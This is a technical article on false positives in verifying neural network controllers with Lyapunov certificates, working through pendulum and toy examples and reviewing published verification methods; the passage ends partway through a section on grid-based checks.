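# False positives in the synthesis of neural controllers and Lyapunov certificates, and the case for a separate trajectory simulation

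## What a Lyapunov certificate claims, and what a false positive is

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system and uses it to compute an input, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. Its goal is usually to bring the system to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and hold it there. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks as controllers because they can handle strongly nonlinear systems, where classical linear designs work only close to the target. Good test runs do not prove that the system reaches its target from every starting state, so many of these methods also train a second function, called a Lyapunov function, which serves as the proof. It is named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, the Russian mathematician who published the idea in 1892.

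A program called the verifier then accepts or rejects the pair. If it accepts, the researchers report a provably stable controller. Sometimes a simulation of that controller shows the system missing its target, and the acceptance turns out to be a false positive. The proof covers less than the phrase "provably stable" suggests, which helps explain how it can disagree with a simulation.

### A pendulum held upright

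The inverted pendulum is the standard small test case: a rod on a pivot, with a motor that has to keep it pointing up. Two numbers describe its state, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. In units where mass, length, gravity and friction all equal one, the pendulum obeys

θ′ = ω,  ω′ = sin θ − ω + u,

where the prime means rate of change over time. Gravity tips the rod over (sin θ), friction slows it (−ω), and u is the torque from the motor. One simple controller is u = −sin θ − θ, which cancels gravity and then pulls the rod back in proportion to its angle. Put that rule into the equations and the input disappears:

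θ′ = ω,  ω′ = −θ − ω.

This is the closed loop, which is the system together with its controller. The state alone now determines what happens next. Both rates are zero at θ = 0, ω = 0, so a pendulum standing upright at rest stays in that state, which is called the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium.

With a neural network in place of the simple rule, nobody can solve the closed-loop equations by hand, and a computer can only follow them from one starting state at a time. Lyapunov's method gets around solving them. Write x for the state, x* for the equilibrium and f(x) for the velocity of the closed loop at x. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number such that

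- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state,
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state other than x*.

The last line is the decrease condition in continuous time. The gradient ∇V contains the slopes of V in each direction, and its product with the velocity is the rate at which V changes along the motion. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) pictures a trajectory lifted onto the surface of V, where it runs downhill towards the minimum at the equilibrium.

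For the pendulum, V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² does the job. It is positive everywhere except upright at rest, and its rate of change is

V′ = (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(−θ − ω) = −θ² − ω²,

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. No trajectory had to come into it.

Digital controllers act in steps, so much of the recent work uses discrete time, where a map g takes each state to the next one. The decrease condition becomes V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0, meaning that V must fall at each step. Many papers require a fixed proportional drop, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) with κ a small positive constant, so that after n steps V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its initial value. The discrete condition doesn't use the gradient of V, so V can be a network with kinks, built from the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through.

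The proof works in one direction only. A valid V shows that the controller works, while a V that fails the conditions shows nothing about the controller at all. Take the same pendulum and the same controller, but try the energy-like function E = (θ² + ω²)/2. Its rate of change is −ω², which is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, say at θ = 0.5, ω = 0. The strict decrease condition fails there, so E is not a Lyapunov function in the sense above. The pendulum converges exactly as before. (A refinement known as LaSalle's invariance principle rescues E, by noting that the pendulum cannot linger at the states where E stands still. The strict inequality is what the verifiers in this literature check.)

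### Why a falling V is not enough

A verifier usually checks the Lyapunov conditions over a box of states, such as |θ| ≤ 1 and |ω| ≤ 1 for the pendulum. Even if V decreases at every state in the box except the equilibrium, a trajectory that starts in the box may not reach the upright position, because it can leave the box, and the conditions were not checked outside it.

If the controller is changed so that the motor cuts out whenever the angle exceeds 1, V still passes the same check with the same numbers, because nothing inside the box has changed. But a pendulum that starts at the corner, θ = 1 and ω = 1, is moving outwards, so it leaves the box at once. The motor cuts out, and the rod topples over and ends up hanging straight down. V met the decrease condition at every state in the box, but the check did not cover the states the trajectory reached outside it.

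The argument holds on a sublevel set, the set of all states at which V is below a chosen value. The lowest value of V on the edge of the box is 5/6, so the states with V < 5/6 form an ellipse that lies inside the box. V would have to rise for a trajectory to leave the ellipse, but it only falls. The ellipse is therefore forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it must level off. It cannot level off at a positive value, because at or above any fixed positive level the rate of fall in the ellipse stays above some minimum. So V tends to zero and the state tends to the equilibrium. The ellipse covers about 59 per cent of the box. V equals 3.5 at the corner, so the start that ended in a fall lies outside the ellipse and the claim does not cover it.

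*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the Lyapunov theorem in this form. If S is a forward invariant set that contains the equilibrium, and V meets the conditions on S, then S lies inside the region of attraction. Invariance is a premise of the theorem and must be established, which checking the decrease condition over a box does not do by itself.

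*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, with a formal proof of the Lyapunov conditions and a simulated trajectory that settles at the target. The paper finds that the set of states where V falls is larger than the sublevel sets inside the checked domain, and takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. It may well be, but the fact that V falls at a state does not show that the state is in the region of attraction, as the corner of the pendulum's box illustrates.

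A continuous trajectory leaving the ellipse has to pass through states where V equals 5/6, but in discrete time a trajectory can jump outside the box in a single step, to a point where V is low, without breaking the decrease condition. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, raise this against earlier methods that check decrease over the whole box and then take the largest sublevel set that fits, because such a set need not be invariant. The criticism does not quite fit one of the methods they name. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, bound how far one step can carry the state beyond the box and pick a level below the lowest value of V in that surrounding region, so trajectories that start in the sublevel set stay there.

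Yang and colleagues combine both requirements in a single test. Every state in the box must either have V at least ρ, which puts it outside the claimed region, or have a next state that is still in the box and has a V lower by the required fraction. This proves invariance directly and often gives a larger region. In their example, a point in the plane moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step, and V is its squared distance from the origin. A point that starts in the square with corners at (±1, ±1) stays there, so the whole square belongs to the region of attraction, but the older recipe certifies only the disc inside it. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that the velocity must not point outwards wherever the claimed region touches a face of the box.

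In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) also distinguish a Lyapunov function from a certificate for a stated region, a distinction that papers often blur. A Lyapunov function on its own shows that some region of attraction exists around the equilibrium, but that region may be tiny. A certificate for a stated region must also show that a set of starting states fixed in advance fits inside a sublevel set on which all the conditions hold. An engineer who needs a drone to recover from a 30-degree tilt needs a certificate for a region that includes that tilt.

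The full claim of a certificate is that every trajectory of a specific closed loop that starts in a specific region converges to a specific equilibrium. The proof no longer applies if any of the three changes.

### The loop that trains and checks

For a few mechanical systems, an engineer can find V by writing down something like the energy and adjusting it. For the rest, most current methods follow a pattern that Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced for neural Lyapunov functions in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). The pattern pairs a learner with a verifier, which they call a falsifier.

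1. Draw a few hundred random states from the domain (500 for the pendulum). Start the controller from a standard linear design and the network for V from random weights.
2. Train both on those states by gradient descent. The loss, which the paper calls the Lyapunov risk, is the average over the sample of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x)), plus V(0)². It is zero when no sampled state violates a condition.
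3. Hand the pair to the verifier, which searches the whole domain, except a small ball around the equilibrium, for a counterexample: a state where V ≤ 0 or ∇V · f ≥ 0.
4. If the verifier finds one, add it to the sample and go back to training. If it proves that there is none, stop and report the pair.

The verifier is needed because the loss can reach zero while violations remain between the sampled states. It also gives the learner states where violations occur, which random sampling would take a long time to find. In the published runs, checking took little time compared with learning, about 2 per cent of the total for the pendulum and 7 per cent for a two-link balancing robot. The controllers in those experiments were almost always linear. Later work made the controller a neural network too.

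Later work also changed when the verifier runs. Wu and colleagues found counterexamples mostly by gradient search, which tries to maximize the violation of the Lyapunov conditions from many starting points and takes little compute. They called their exact verifier only between rounds of training. Yang and colleagues trained on gradient search alone and ran the verifier after training had finished. Neither change weakens the result as long as the last check is a proof, because the counterexamples only guide training.

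That final verdict can come from rather different programs.

Solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic search for a state that satisfies the negation of the Lyapunov conditions. The usual choice is dReal, which handles sines and exponentials. If it finds that no such state exists, this proves that the Lyapunov conditions hold. If it returns a state, that state may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the negation.

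Wu and colleagues use mixed-integer programming. They encode each ReLU unit with a binary variable and bound the nonlinear dynamics above and below by linear functions on small pieces of the domain. If the resulting program has no solution, no violation exists.

Bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on a quantity over a whole box of states by passing linear bounds back through every operation in the network and the dynamics. The leading tool is alpha-beta-CROWN. If the bound decides whether the condition holds on a box, the tool is finished with that box. Otherwise, it splits the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and tries again. It outputs "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

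Dense sampling evaluates the conditions at many states, often chosen by gradient search, and passes the pair if it finds few or no violations. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which treats systems whose parameters drift over time, passes a pair when the share of such adversarial samples that violate the decrease condition stays below a small threshold such as 1 per cent. It also checks simulated trajectories. These checks give evidence but not proof, and the paper calls them an empirical evaluation.

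People turn from proof to sampling because proofs can take too long to compute. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, timed two of these tools on the same trained pairs of controllers and certificates. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional textbook system, dReal took almost eleven hours and alpha-beta-CROWN took four seconds. On the four-dimensional cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, alpha-beta-CROWN needed about 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. For their six-dimensional systems, they tested the full conditions with gradient search instead, and for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor they used only simulated trajectories.

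### Verdict, certificate, controller

"The controller is verified" can mean any of three things. It can mean that the verifier accepted the controller and certificate in one run. It can mean that the certificate is valid, meaning that V meets every premise of the theorem, including invariance, for the actual closed loop on the reported region. Or it can mean that the controller stabilises the system, meaning that trajectories from the reported region converge.

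By the theorem, a controller with a valid certificate stabilises the system. A controller can also work when the V paired with it fails as a certificate, as in the example of the energy function E. To conclude that an accepted certificate is valid, we must assume that the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only when the conditions it was given are true, and that those conditions together imply the theorem's premises.

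The theorem rules out two of the eight combinations, those that pair a valid certificate with a failing controller, and the other six all occur.

| Case | Verifier accepts | Certificate valid | Controller stabilises | Example | What simulation shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound result | yes | yes | yes | The pendulum with V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω², reported for V < 5/6 | Convergence |
| Lucky acceptance | yes | no | yes | A sampling verifier passes the energy E, because random states almost never have ω exactly zero | Convergence |
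| False positive | yes | no | no | The pendulum whose motor cuts out, reported as stable on the whole box | The corner start ends hanging down |
| False alarm | no | yes | yes | dReal returns a state that violates only the loosened formula | Convergence |
| Good controller, bad V | no | no | yes | A verifier rejects E at θ = 0.5, ω = 0 | Convergence |
| Correct rejection | no | no | no | An early round of training, with a controller that drops the pendulum | Failure, if a failing start is among those tried |

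A false positive is an accepted pair whose controller does not behave as reported in the stated region. The stated region is part of the definition. For the pendulum with the cut-out motor, the result is sound if it is reported for the ellipse V < 5/6, but the same controller and the same V are a false positive if they are reported for the whole box.

A false alarm is a rejection, or a reported counterexample, when the conditions in fact hold. False alarms waste time and, as Edwards and colleagues note of dReal, can keep the training loop from ever finishing, but they don't lead to a bad controller being published. Chang and colleagues add the states from these false counterexamples to the training sample, where they do no harm. An "unknown" from a verifier that ran out of time also counts as a rejection, since it proves nothing either way.

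For someone who wants a theorem, a lucky acceptance should also count as a false positive, because the published proof is wrong. The narrower definition is useful because a simulation can settle whether a case meets it, and because it picks out the cases where the controller would fail its user. Lucky acceptances still count against the verifier, since the same check may accept a failing controller in the next pair.

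The last column of the table has only two kinds of entry because a simulation follows trajectories, which tests the controller but not V. Among accepted pairs, it can expose false positives if it includes a starting state from which the controller fails, but it cannot distinguish a sound result from a lucky acceptance. Among rejected pairs, it cannot distinguish a false alarm from a good controller with a bad V. Recording V along each trajectory helps somewhat. *Neural-NPV Control* does this, checking both that the state converges and that V decreases throughout. A rise in V would reveal a bad certificate even on a trajectory that converges, but only at states that some trajectory visits.

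Good controllers with bad certificates are common. Li and colleagues train in two stages: the first produces a rough controller and V, and the second removes counterexamples. When they stopped after the first stage, on the cartpole and on a six-dimensional quadrotor, none of the controller and V pairs passed gradient search, but all of them passed the trajectory test. With both stages, every pair passed both tests. For the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, even the full procedure left violations that a longer gradient search could still find, while more than a million simulated trajectories from the claimed region all converged. Those violations show that V is not a valid Lyapunov function on the whole region, however many trajectories converge, but they are not evidence that the drone falls.

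If the simulation is accurate and runs the same closed loop, one trajectory that starts in the stated region and does not converge proves an accepted certificate invalid, though it does not show which premise failed. Chang and colleagues compared their pendulum result with a polynomial Lyapunov function from sum-of-squares programming, an older technique that searches for polynomials that can be written as sums of squares. The polynomial passed the solver's complete check, but in their simulations many trajectories that started inside its region left it. A trajectory cannot leave a sublevel set on which V decreases, so the check and the simulation cannot have covered the same closed loop on the same region.

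Such a mismatch can occur without a bug in the solver. In the example with the cut-out motor, the verifier's task was to confirm that V falls throughout the box, and it did so correctly. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about two published continuous-time methods, one of them *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The trained controllers need not output the torque that holds the system at its target. When they don't, the target is not an equilibrium of the closed loop, and the convergence guarantee fails however carefully the solver worked. dReal's search skips a small ball around the target, so it never checks the target itself, the one state where the problem would be obvious.

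## The region around the equilibrium that the verifier skips

Papers in this literature commonly leave a ball around the target unchecked, as Chang and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues name two customary ways of relaxing the Lyapunov conditions near the target. One is to check the conditions only at states farther from the target than a small distance ε, and the other is to ignore small violations.

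### Why the check breaks down near the target

Nothing moves at the equilibrium, so V′ is zero there, and V is zero by definition. Both are nearly zero close by. For the pendulum with V′ = −θ² − ω², V falls at a rate of r² at distance r from upright, which is 0.0001 at r = 0.01. With a precision of 0.001, dReal may loosen the formula by that much, so it can return any state within about 0.03 of upright as a counterexample even though V is a valid Lyapunov function. These false alarms can keep the training loop from finishing.

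Bound propagation has a similar problem. Its simplest form replaces each variable with its range. On a box where θ and ω both lie between −h and h, this gives the expression (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(−θ − ω) an upper bound of 10h², while its true maximum is zero. Halving h divides the bound by four but never makes it negative. The method works away from the equilibrium because, when a box is small compared with its distance from that point, the bound is close enough to the true maximum to prove that the expression is negative.

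Some violations near the target are real. If the lowest point of a trained V lies slightly to one side of the target, V has a slope at the target and increases along the motion on one side of it, however small the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues regard violations near the target as unavoidable for their V, because training pushes V towards zero at the target but cannot make it exactly zero. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, give arithmetic underflow, in which the computer rounds very small numbers to zero, as a reason for excluding a ball around the target.

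Cutting out a ball around the target avoids these difficulties. The verifier can then prove that V is positive and decreases everywhere between the surface of the ball and the edge of the domain. But it no longer proves anything inside the ball, not even that V = 0 at the target or that the target is an equilibrium.

### A hill that passes the test

In the one-dimensional system x′ = x, the target x = 0 is an unstable equilibrium. From any other start, |x| grows by a factor of e in each unit of time. Suppose the candidate is V = 2 − x² and the verifier checks the states with 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. On those states V is positive, since it lies between 1 and 1.99, and it decreases, since its rate of change is −2x · x = −2x², which is at most −0.02. The verifier accepts the candidate because both conditions do hold where it checks them, but a trajectory that starts at 0.1 passes 1 after 2.3 units of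 time and never comes back.

V is highest at the target, and trajectories move away from the target as V decreases. Two further checks would expose this false positive. The first is whether V is 0 at the target, and here V(0) is 2. The second is whether a sublevel set closes around the origin. The states with V ≤ 1.5 are those with |x| ≥ 0.71, which form two strips along the edges of the domain. The method that gave the pendulum its ellipse keeps the states where V is below its lowest value on the edge. Here it gives an empty set, because V equals 1 on the edge and is higher everywhere inside.

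The hill meets both conditions that Chang and colleagues gave their solver, which did not include V(0) = 0. The V(0)² term in their training loss discourages hills, but a run ends once the solver finds no counterexample, regardless of the loss.

Checking V(0) separately would not be enough either. The system x′ = x still gives a false positive if the summit of V has a narrow pit, with V = 199x² for |x| ≤ 0.1 and V = 2 − x² beyond. The two pieces meet at 1.99, V(0) is zero, V is positive everywhere else, and outside the ball it falls as before, yet every trajectory still leaves. The training samples may not reveal the pit, because a ball of radius 0.2 covers only 0.2 per cent of a square that extends from −4 to 4 in both directions, so about one of 500 random training states would land in the ball.

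The sublevel-set check catches the pit if it requires some sublevel set to contain the whole excluded ball and lie inside the domain. With the pit, only states with |x| < 0.071 are below the edge value. These all lie inside the ball, so the certificate fails the check. When a certificate passes, the argument for the pendulum's ellipse applies everywhere outside the ball, so every trajectory that starts in the set reaches the ball in finite time.

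### A bowl with a circle at the bottom

Reaching the ball is not the same as reaching the target. Consider a system in the plane whose distance r from the target obeys

r′ = 100r(0.0025 − r²),

while the state turns around the target at a steady rate. V = r² is a proper bowl, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and its sublevel sets are discs. Its rate of change is V′ = 200r²(0.0025 − r²). That is −0.015 at r = 0.1, and V falls faster farther out. A verifier that excludes a ball of radius 0.1 accepts this pair, and the checks that exposed the hill and the pit find nothing wrong.

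Inside the ball, the bracket changes sign at r = 0.05. States with r < 0.05 move away from the target, and their distance from it grows at first by a factor of e every four units of time. Every trajectory that doesn't start at the target converges to the circle of radius 0.05. A trajectory that starts at r = 1 enters the ball after 0.57 units of time, is at r = 0.0502 after ten, and never gets closer to the target than 0.05.

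Whether this is a false positive depends on what the paper reports. It would be correct to report that trajectories converge to within 0.1 of the target, but not that they start in a region of attraction, because only one starting point converges to the equilibrium. A five-centimetre wobble is harmless in a lane-keeping car but is a failure in a machine that places chips on a circuit board.

### 240 test cases

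Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined what such verifiers accept in practice in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*. Earlier papers had tested their methods on one fixed set of parameters per system, so Lu and colleagues varied the parameters. They used 150 cases of the inverted pendulum (five masses, three rod lengths and ten random seeds) and 90 cases of a vehicle following a curved path (three path curvatures, three speeds and ten seeds). The vehicle's state was its distance from the path and its heading error. The domain was a square, with both state variables ranging from −4 to 4 for the pendulum and from −0.8 to 0.8 for the vehicle.

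Lu and colleagues compared three earlier methods with their own. Chang and colleagues' method uses a linear controller. A 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues passes a linear controller's output through tanh, which keeps the control input within its limits. Both methods exclude a ball around the equilibrium from verification, with radius 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the vehicle. The pendulum's ball extends to more than eleven degrees of tilt. A 2021 method by Dai and colleagues trains a neural controller, and Lu and colleagues list no excluded ball for it.

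Their own method builds V to be zero at the target and computes the controller from the slope of V, so training only has to meet the decrease condition. They check this condition without excluding any region, on a grid of points 0.002 apart for the pendulum and 0.001 apart for the vehicle, but a grid check is not a proof. The grid needs no excluded region around the target because the check only uses the sign of V′ at each point, and even at the points nearest the target, V′ is far larger in magnitude than any rounding error.

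Each method ran with and without a "shaping term", which is added to the training loss to pull V towards a multiple of the squared distance from the target. The success rates below are the share of cases in which the verifier accepted a pair.

| Method | Excluded ball | Pendulum | Pendulum, with shaping | Vehicle | Vehicle, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, own controller | none | 90.0% | 98.7% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
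| Lu and colleagues, tanh controller | vehicle only | 90.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Lu and colleagues, linear controller | vehicle only | failed | failed | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | both | 12.0% | 36.7% | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | both | 54.7% | 89.3% | failed | failed |
| Dai and colleagues | none | 69.3% | not run | 28.9% | not run |

Dai and colleagues' method has no figures with shaping because a single case could take five hours.

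Lu and colleagues identify three types of result from the two methods that always exclude a ball. In an "acceptable" result, the Lyapunov conditions almost hold, but the lowest point of V lies slightly off the target, and the simulated trajectories converge to a point near it. In a "rough" result, the decrease condition fails in a patch around the target. The verifier accepts the result if the patch fits inside the excluded ball. If training cannot shrink the patch that far, the verifier keeps rejecting and the run counts as a failure. In a "fake" result, V passes the check but is not a Lyapunov function, and Lu and colleagues warn that the controller may fail to stabilise the system. The hill is a one-dimensional fake result, and the circle is a rough result.

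The paper shows examples of these types but does not count them. Chang and colleagues' method without shaping produced 82 accepted pairs for the pendulum, and the number of false positives among them could be one or dozens. A rough result does not always mean a bad controller, since the decrease condition can fail near the target because V is badly shaped there, even though the controller brings the system to the target.

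A pair that passes the full check also passes the check with a ball cut out, so the exclusion can only add acceptances. For any given pair, it therefore can't explain the older methods' low success rates, which Lu and colleagues blame on the excluded regions. It might still harm training, since the verifier never returns a counterexample from inside the ball and the learner isn't corrected there. Runs of the same methods with a smaller ball would have helped settle this, but the paper reports none.

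The results for the paper's own variants suggest the opposite. On the vehicle without shaping, the tanh controller with an excluded ball had the best score in the table, succeeding in all 90 cases, while the paper's main method, with no ball, succeeded in 50. Lu and colleagues explain that the linear and tanh controllers needed the ball because they cannot fully stabilise the vehicle, which means they do not quite bring it to its target.

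The paper also slightly overstates the strength of the older methods when it says that passing their check proves convergence to the excluded region. The hill-shaped V passes that check, but its trajectories move away from the region. Lu and colleagues do look for a closed contour of V around the target, but only after a run has counted as a success, to measure the area of the region of attraction. The shaping term probably makes hills rarer, because it pulls V towards a bowl shape, though they did not test this.

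The paper's own V has a gap too, because it can be zero away from the target. It is a squared distance between network outputs plus the term k log(1 + (Σ(sᵢ − sᵢ*))²), where s is the state and s* the target. The paper relies on the second term to keep V positive everywhere but at the target. As printed, that term squares the sum of the deviations, so it is also zero where they cancel, such as at θ = 0.5, ω = −0.5. V is positive there only if the first term is. A complete check of the decrease condition would still detect a second zero of V, because V would have a minimum there and could not decrease.

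### Proving convergence to the excluded region

Wu and colleagues keep the excluded region but prove what follows from it. They work in discrete time, and their ball is a small box in which every coordinate is below ε in size. A controller and V are ε-stable on a region R if

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every state of R outside the ball,
- V falls by more than a fixed amount ζ in one step from every such state.

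Their theorem needs three more assumptions. A sublevel set must contain the ball, and no single step from that set may leave R. The dynamics, V and the controller must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output of each changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. The controller's output at the target must be within c₁ε of the input that holds the system there, for some constant c₁.

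Then every trajectory that starts in the sublevel set reaches the ball in finite time. V starts at V(x₀), decreases by more than ζ at each step outside the ball, and cannot go below zero there, so the trajectory reaches the ball after at most about V(x₀)/ζ steps.

It may leave again, but not by much. One step from inside the ball can go only as far as the Lipschitz constants allow, which keeps V at or below c₂ε, where

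c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. From there V has to fall again until the trajectory is back in the ball. So from some step on, the trajectory stays where V ≤ c₂ε and returns to the ball infinitely often, provided that c₂ε is below the level of the certified set and the box of size c₂ε fits inside R.

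Wu and colleagues expect such conditions to be easy to meet when R is much larger than the ball. But the constants can be large for neural networks. If L_V is 5, L_f is 1.1 and L_π + c₁ is 10, then c₂ is 55, and a ball of radius 0.1 only guarantees that V stays at or below 5.5. In three of their four test systems, the holding input is zero, so they satisfy the assumption about the controller's output by using a network without constant terms, which outputs exactly zero at the target. For the fourth, they propose checking the assumption after training.

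The theorem also states that the final distance from the target can be as small as one likes if ε is small enough. This applies to a pair that passes the check at ever smaller ε, so it does not rule out the circle for a pair checked at a single ε.

Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set, the states with V ≤ c₁, instead of a ball. Their verifier checks that V falls at every state of the domain where V lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂. It also checks that the velocity points inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the domain. If both hold, every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time and never leaves it, because V falls everywhere just outside the smaller set. The hill fails the second check because the velocity points outwards at the edge of the domain.

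When the verifier finds a violation near the lower limit, it raises c₁ just enough to exclude that violation, so the check determines the size of the excluded set. Li and colleagues report that this set takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region in all their two- and four-dimensional systems. For the six-dimensional systems, where they only searched for violations and had no proof, none of 50 million random samples landed in the excluded set.

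The percentages are small partly because the certified regions are large. For the pendulum with a strong motor, the excluded set has an area of 0.36, nearly three times that of a ball with radius 0.2. Judging how precisely the rod stands upright requires the area rather than the percentage.

The theorem also works with a very thin band. For a six-dimensional drone model, Li and colleagues proved decrease only where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took about 58 hours of computation. This shows that a drone that starts with V ≤ 0.2 stays in that region, but not that it gets any closer to its target.

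The guarantee that trajectories stay inside does not carry over to a ball. Huang and colleagues, who study systems that switch between several modes, conclude that every trajectory will enter the excluded ball and remain in it. Wu and colleagues prove less than this, and the conclusion is not true in general, even with a single mode. For example, let V = x² + 4y² and let the ball have radius 0.1. Suppose the state circles the target roughly along the ellipses on which V is constant, with V falling slightly outside the ball and rising again inside it. The state can settle into an orbit with V just under 0.04, which passes through the ball near (0, ±0.1) and reaches almost x = ±0.2. The trajectory then leaves the ball twice on every lap, even though V falls everywhere outside the ball.

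In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) follow Wu and colleagues in excluding a ball, but they are more careful about what this leaves unproven. They state that it can give practical guarantees but does not establish convergence to the target itself. A few paragraphs later, the proposition that supplies their certified regions concludes that trajectories do converge to the target. It assumes that V falls at every state except the target, which their verifier has not established inside the ball.

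One of their designs for V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is an invertible network with upper and lower limits on how much it can stretch distances. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, and each of its sublevel sets is a single region around the target, which rules out both the hill and the pit. The circle remains possible, because no design of V alone can make the closed loop converge to the target inside the ball.

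### Proofs that include the target

The skipped region needs a different kind of proof, and a classical one works for many systems. Near the target, the closed loop is close to a linear system x′ = Ax, where x is the deviation from the target and A is the Jacobian, the matrix of the closed loop's partial derivatives at the target. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the linear system converges, and a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic V for it. The remaining step is to find how far from the target this V still decreases along the true system's trajectories.

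Give the pendulum the simpler controller u = −2θ, which no longer cancels gravity exactly. The closed loop becomes

θ′ = ω,  ω′ = −θ − ω + (sin θ − θ).

Apart from the last bracket this is the linear system from before, so V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² is the natural candidate, and

V′ = −θ² − ω² + (θ + 2ω)(sin θ − θ).

The difference between sin θ and θ is at most |θ|³/6, and |θ + 2ω| is at most √5 · r, so V′ ≤ −r²(1 − 0.38r²). V′ is therefore negative at every nonzero distance r up to 1.6 from the target. Factoring out r² makes the proof work because the bracket stays close to 1 near the target, well above zero, even though the decrease itself shrinks to zero there.

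The two proofs can then be joined. The trained V proves that the trajectory enters a ball of radius 0.2, say, and the quadratic V proves that it converges from there. This works because the smallest sublevel set of the quadratic V that contains the ball extends no farther than 0.33 from the target, well within 1.6. The eigenvalues alone would have shown that the target is unstable in both toy systems, since small deviations from it grow at a rate of 1 in the hill's system and 0.25 in the circle's.

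The linear approximation does not always exist. A ReLU network without constant terms, as Wu and colleagues suggest, has its kinks at the target, so the closed loop may have no Jacobian there. In other systems the approximation exists but doesn't show whether the equilibrium is stable. The system x₁′ = −x₁³ − x₂², x₂′ = x₁x₂ − x₂³ has no linear part, yet V = x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴, so every trajectory converges to the origin.

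That system is one of the problems in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026). *LLM2Cert* collects 80 verification problems from earlier work, adds 25 new ones, and states all of them without excluded regions or tolerances. Of the 29 problems from the literature that concern stability or a region of attraction, 21 originally had an excluded ball, with radii from 0.01 to 0.4. Three of the other eight came from papers that had combined dReal with a local check based on the Jacobian, one of them for a ten-dimensional system.

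In this method, a language model proposes V, and a controller if the problem needs one, as explicit formulas. A quick test on sampled states filters out bad proposals. Solvers then try to prove each condition, and any conditions they can't prove go to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. The language model writes the proof and revises it in response to Lean's error messages, but it is not allowed to change the statement being proved. If the proof fails, the model proposes another V. Such a proof works even near the target, because −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴ is negative whenever x₁ and x₂ are not both zero, and the proof does not depend on numerical precision.

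The method proved 81 of the 105 problems, including 21 of 26 on stability and 8 of 12 on regions of attraction. The other problems concerned safety and forward invariance. When Cao and colleagues gave the 81 certificates to the solvers alone, the solvers settled all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. So an excluded region is often unnecessary for polynomial systems, even without Lean.

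Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier programs. On the 51 problems that at least one of these programs could handle, the programs had accepted certificates for 19 under their own conditions. Only 11 of the 19 passed when the excluded regions and tolerances were removed. The other eight are not necessarily false positives, and these results don't show that any trajectory misses its target. dReal was inconclusive for four of them. The other four came from a program that relies on approximate numerical optimisation, and they failed the stricter recheck.

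In one case, the stricter statement exposed an error that excluding the ball had hidden. The target was not an equilibrium under the controller that Zhou and colleagues used for the path-following vehicle, so Cao and colleagues had to change the problem and ask for a new controller.

The method has not yet been applied to the systems for which most researchers exclude a ball around the equilibrium. Its certificates and controllers are short formulas, not trained networks, and Cao and colleagues leave combining it with neural synthesis to future work.

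## Checks made only at sample points

A verifier that excludes no region can still accept a bad pair if it tests the Lyapunov conditions at only finitely many states, because V may rise between them. The stretch where V rises can be too narrow for the test to find and still stop almost half of all trajectories.

### A narrow bump

Consider a system with a single state x between 0 and 1 and its target at 0:

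x′ = −x + 1.2 · exp(−((x − 0.55)/0.01)²).

The first term pulls the state towards the target, and the second pushes it away. The push is significant only near x = 0.55, where it peaks at 1.2. It is almost zero at x = 0.52 and x = 0.58, and at the target it is below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. A trained controller could produce such a spike between two of its training samples. The candidate Lyapunov function is V = x²/2, so V′ = x · x′.

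Suppose the verifier tests V′ on a grid with spacing 0.1. The grid points closest to the bump are 0.5 and 0.6, where the push is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. To ten decimal places, V′ equals −x² at every grid point. V′ is therefore negative at every grid point except the target, so the verifier accepts.

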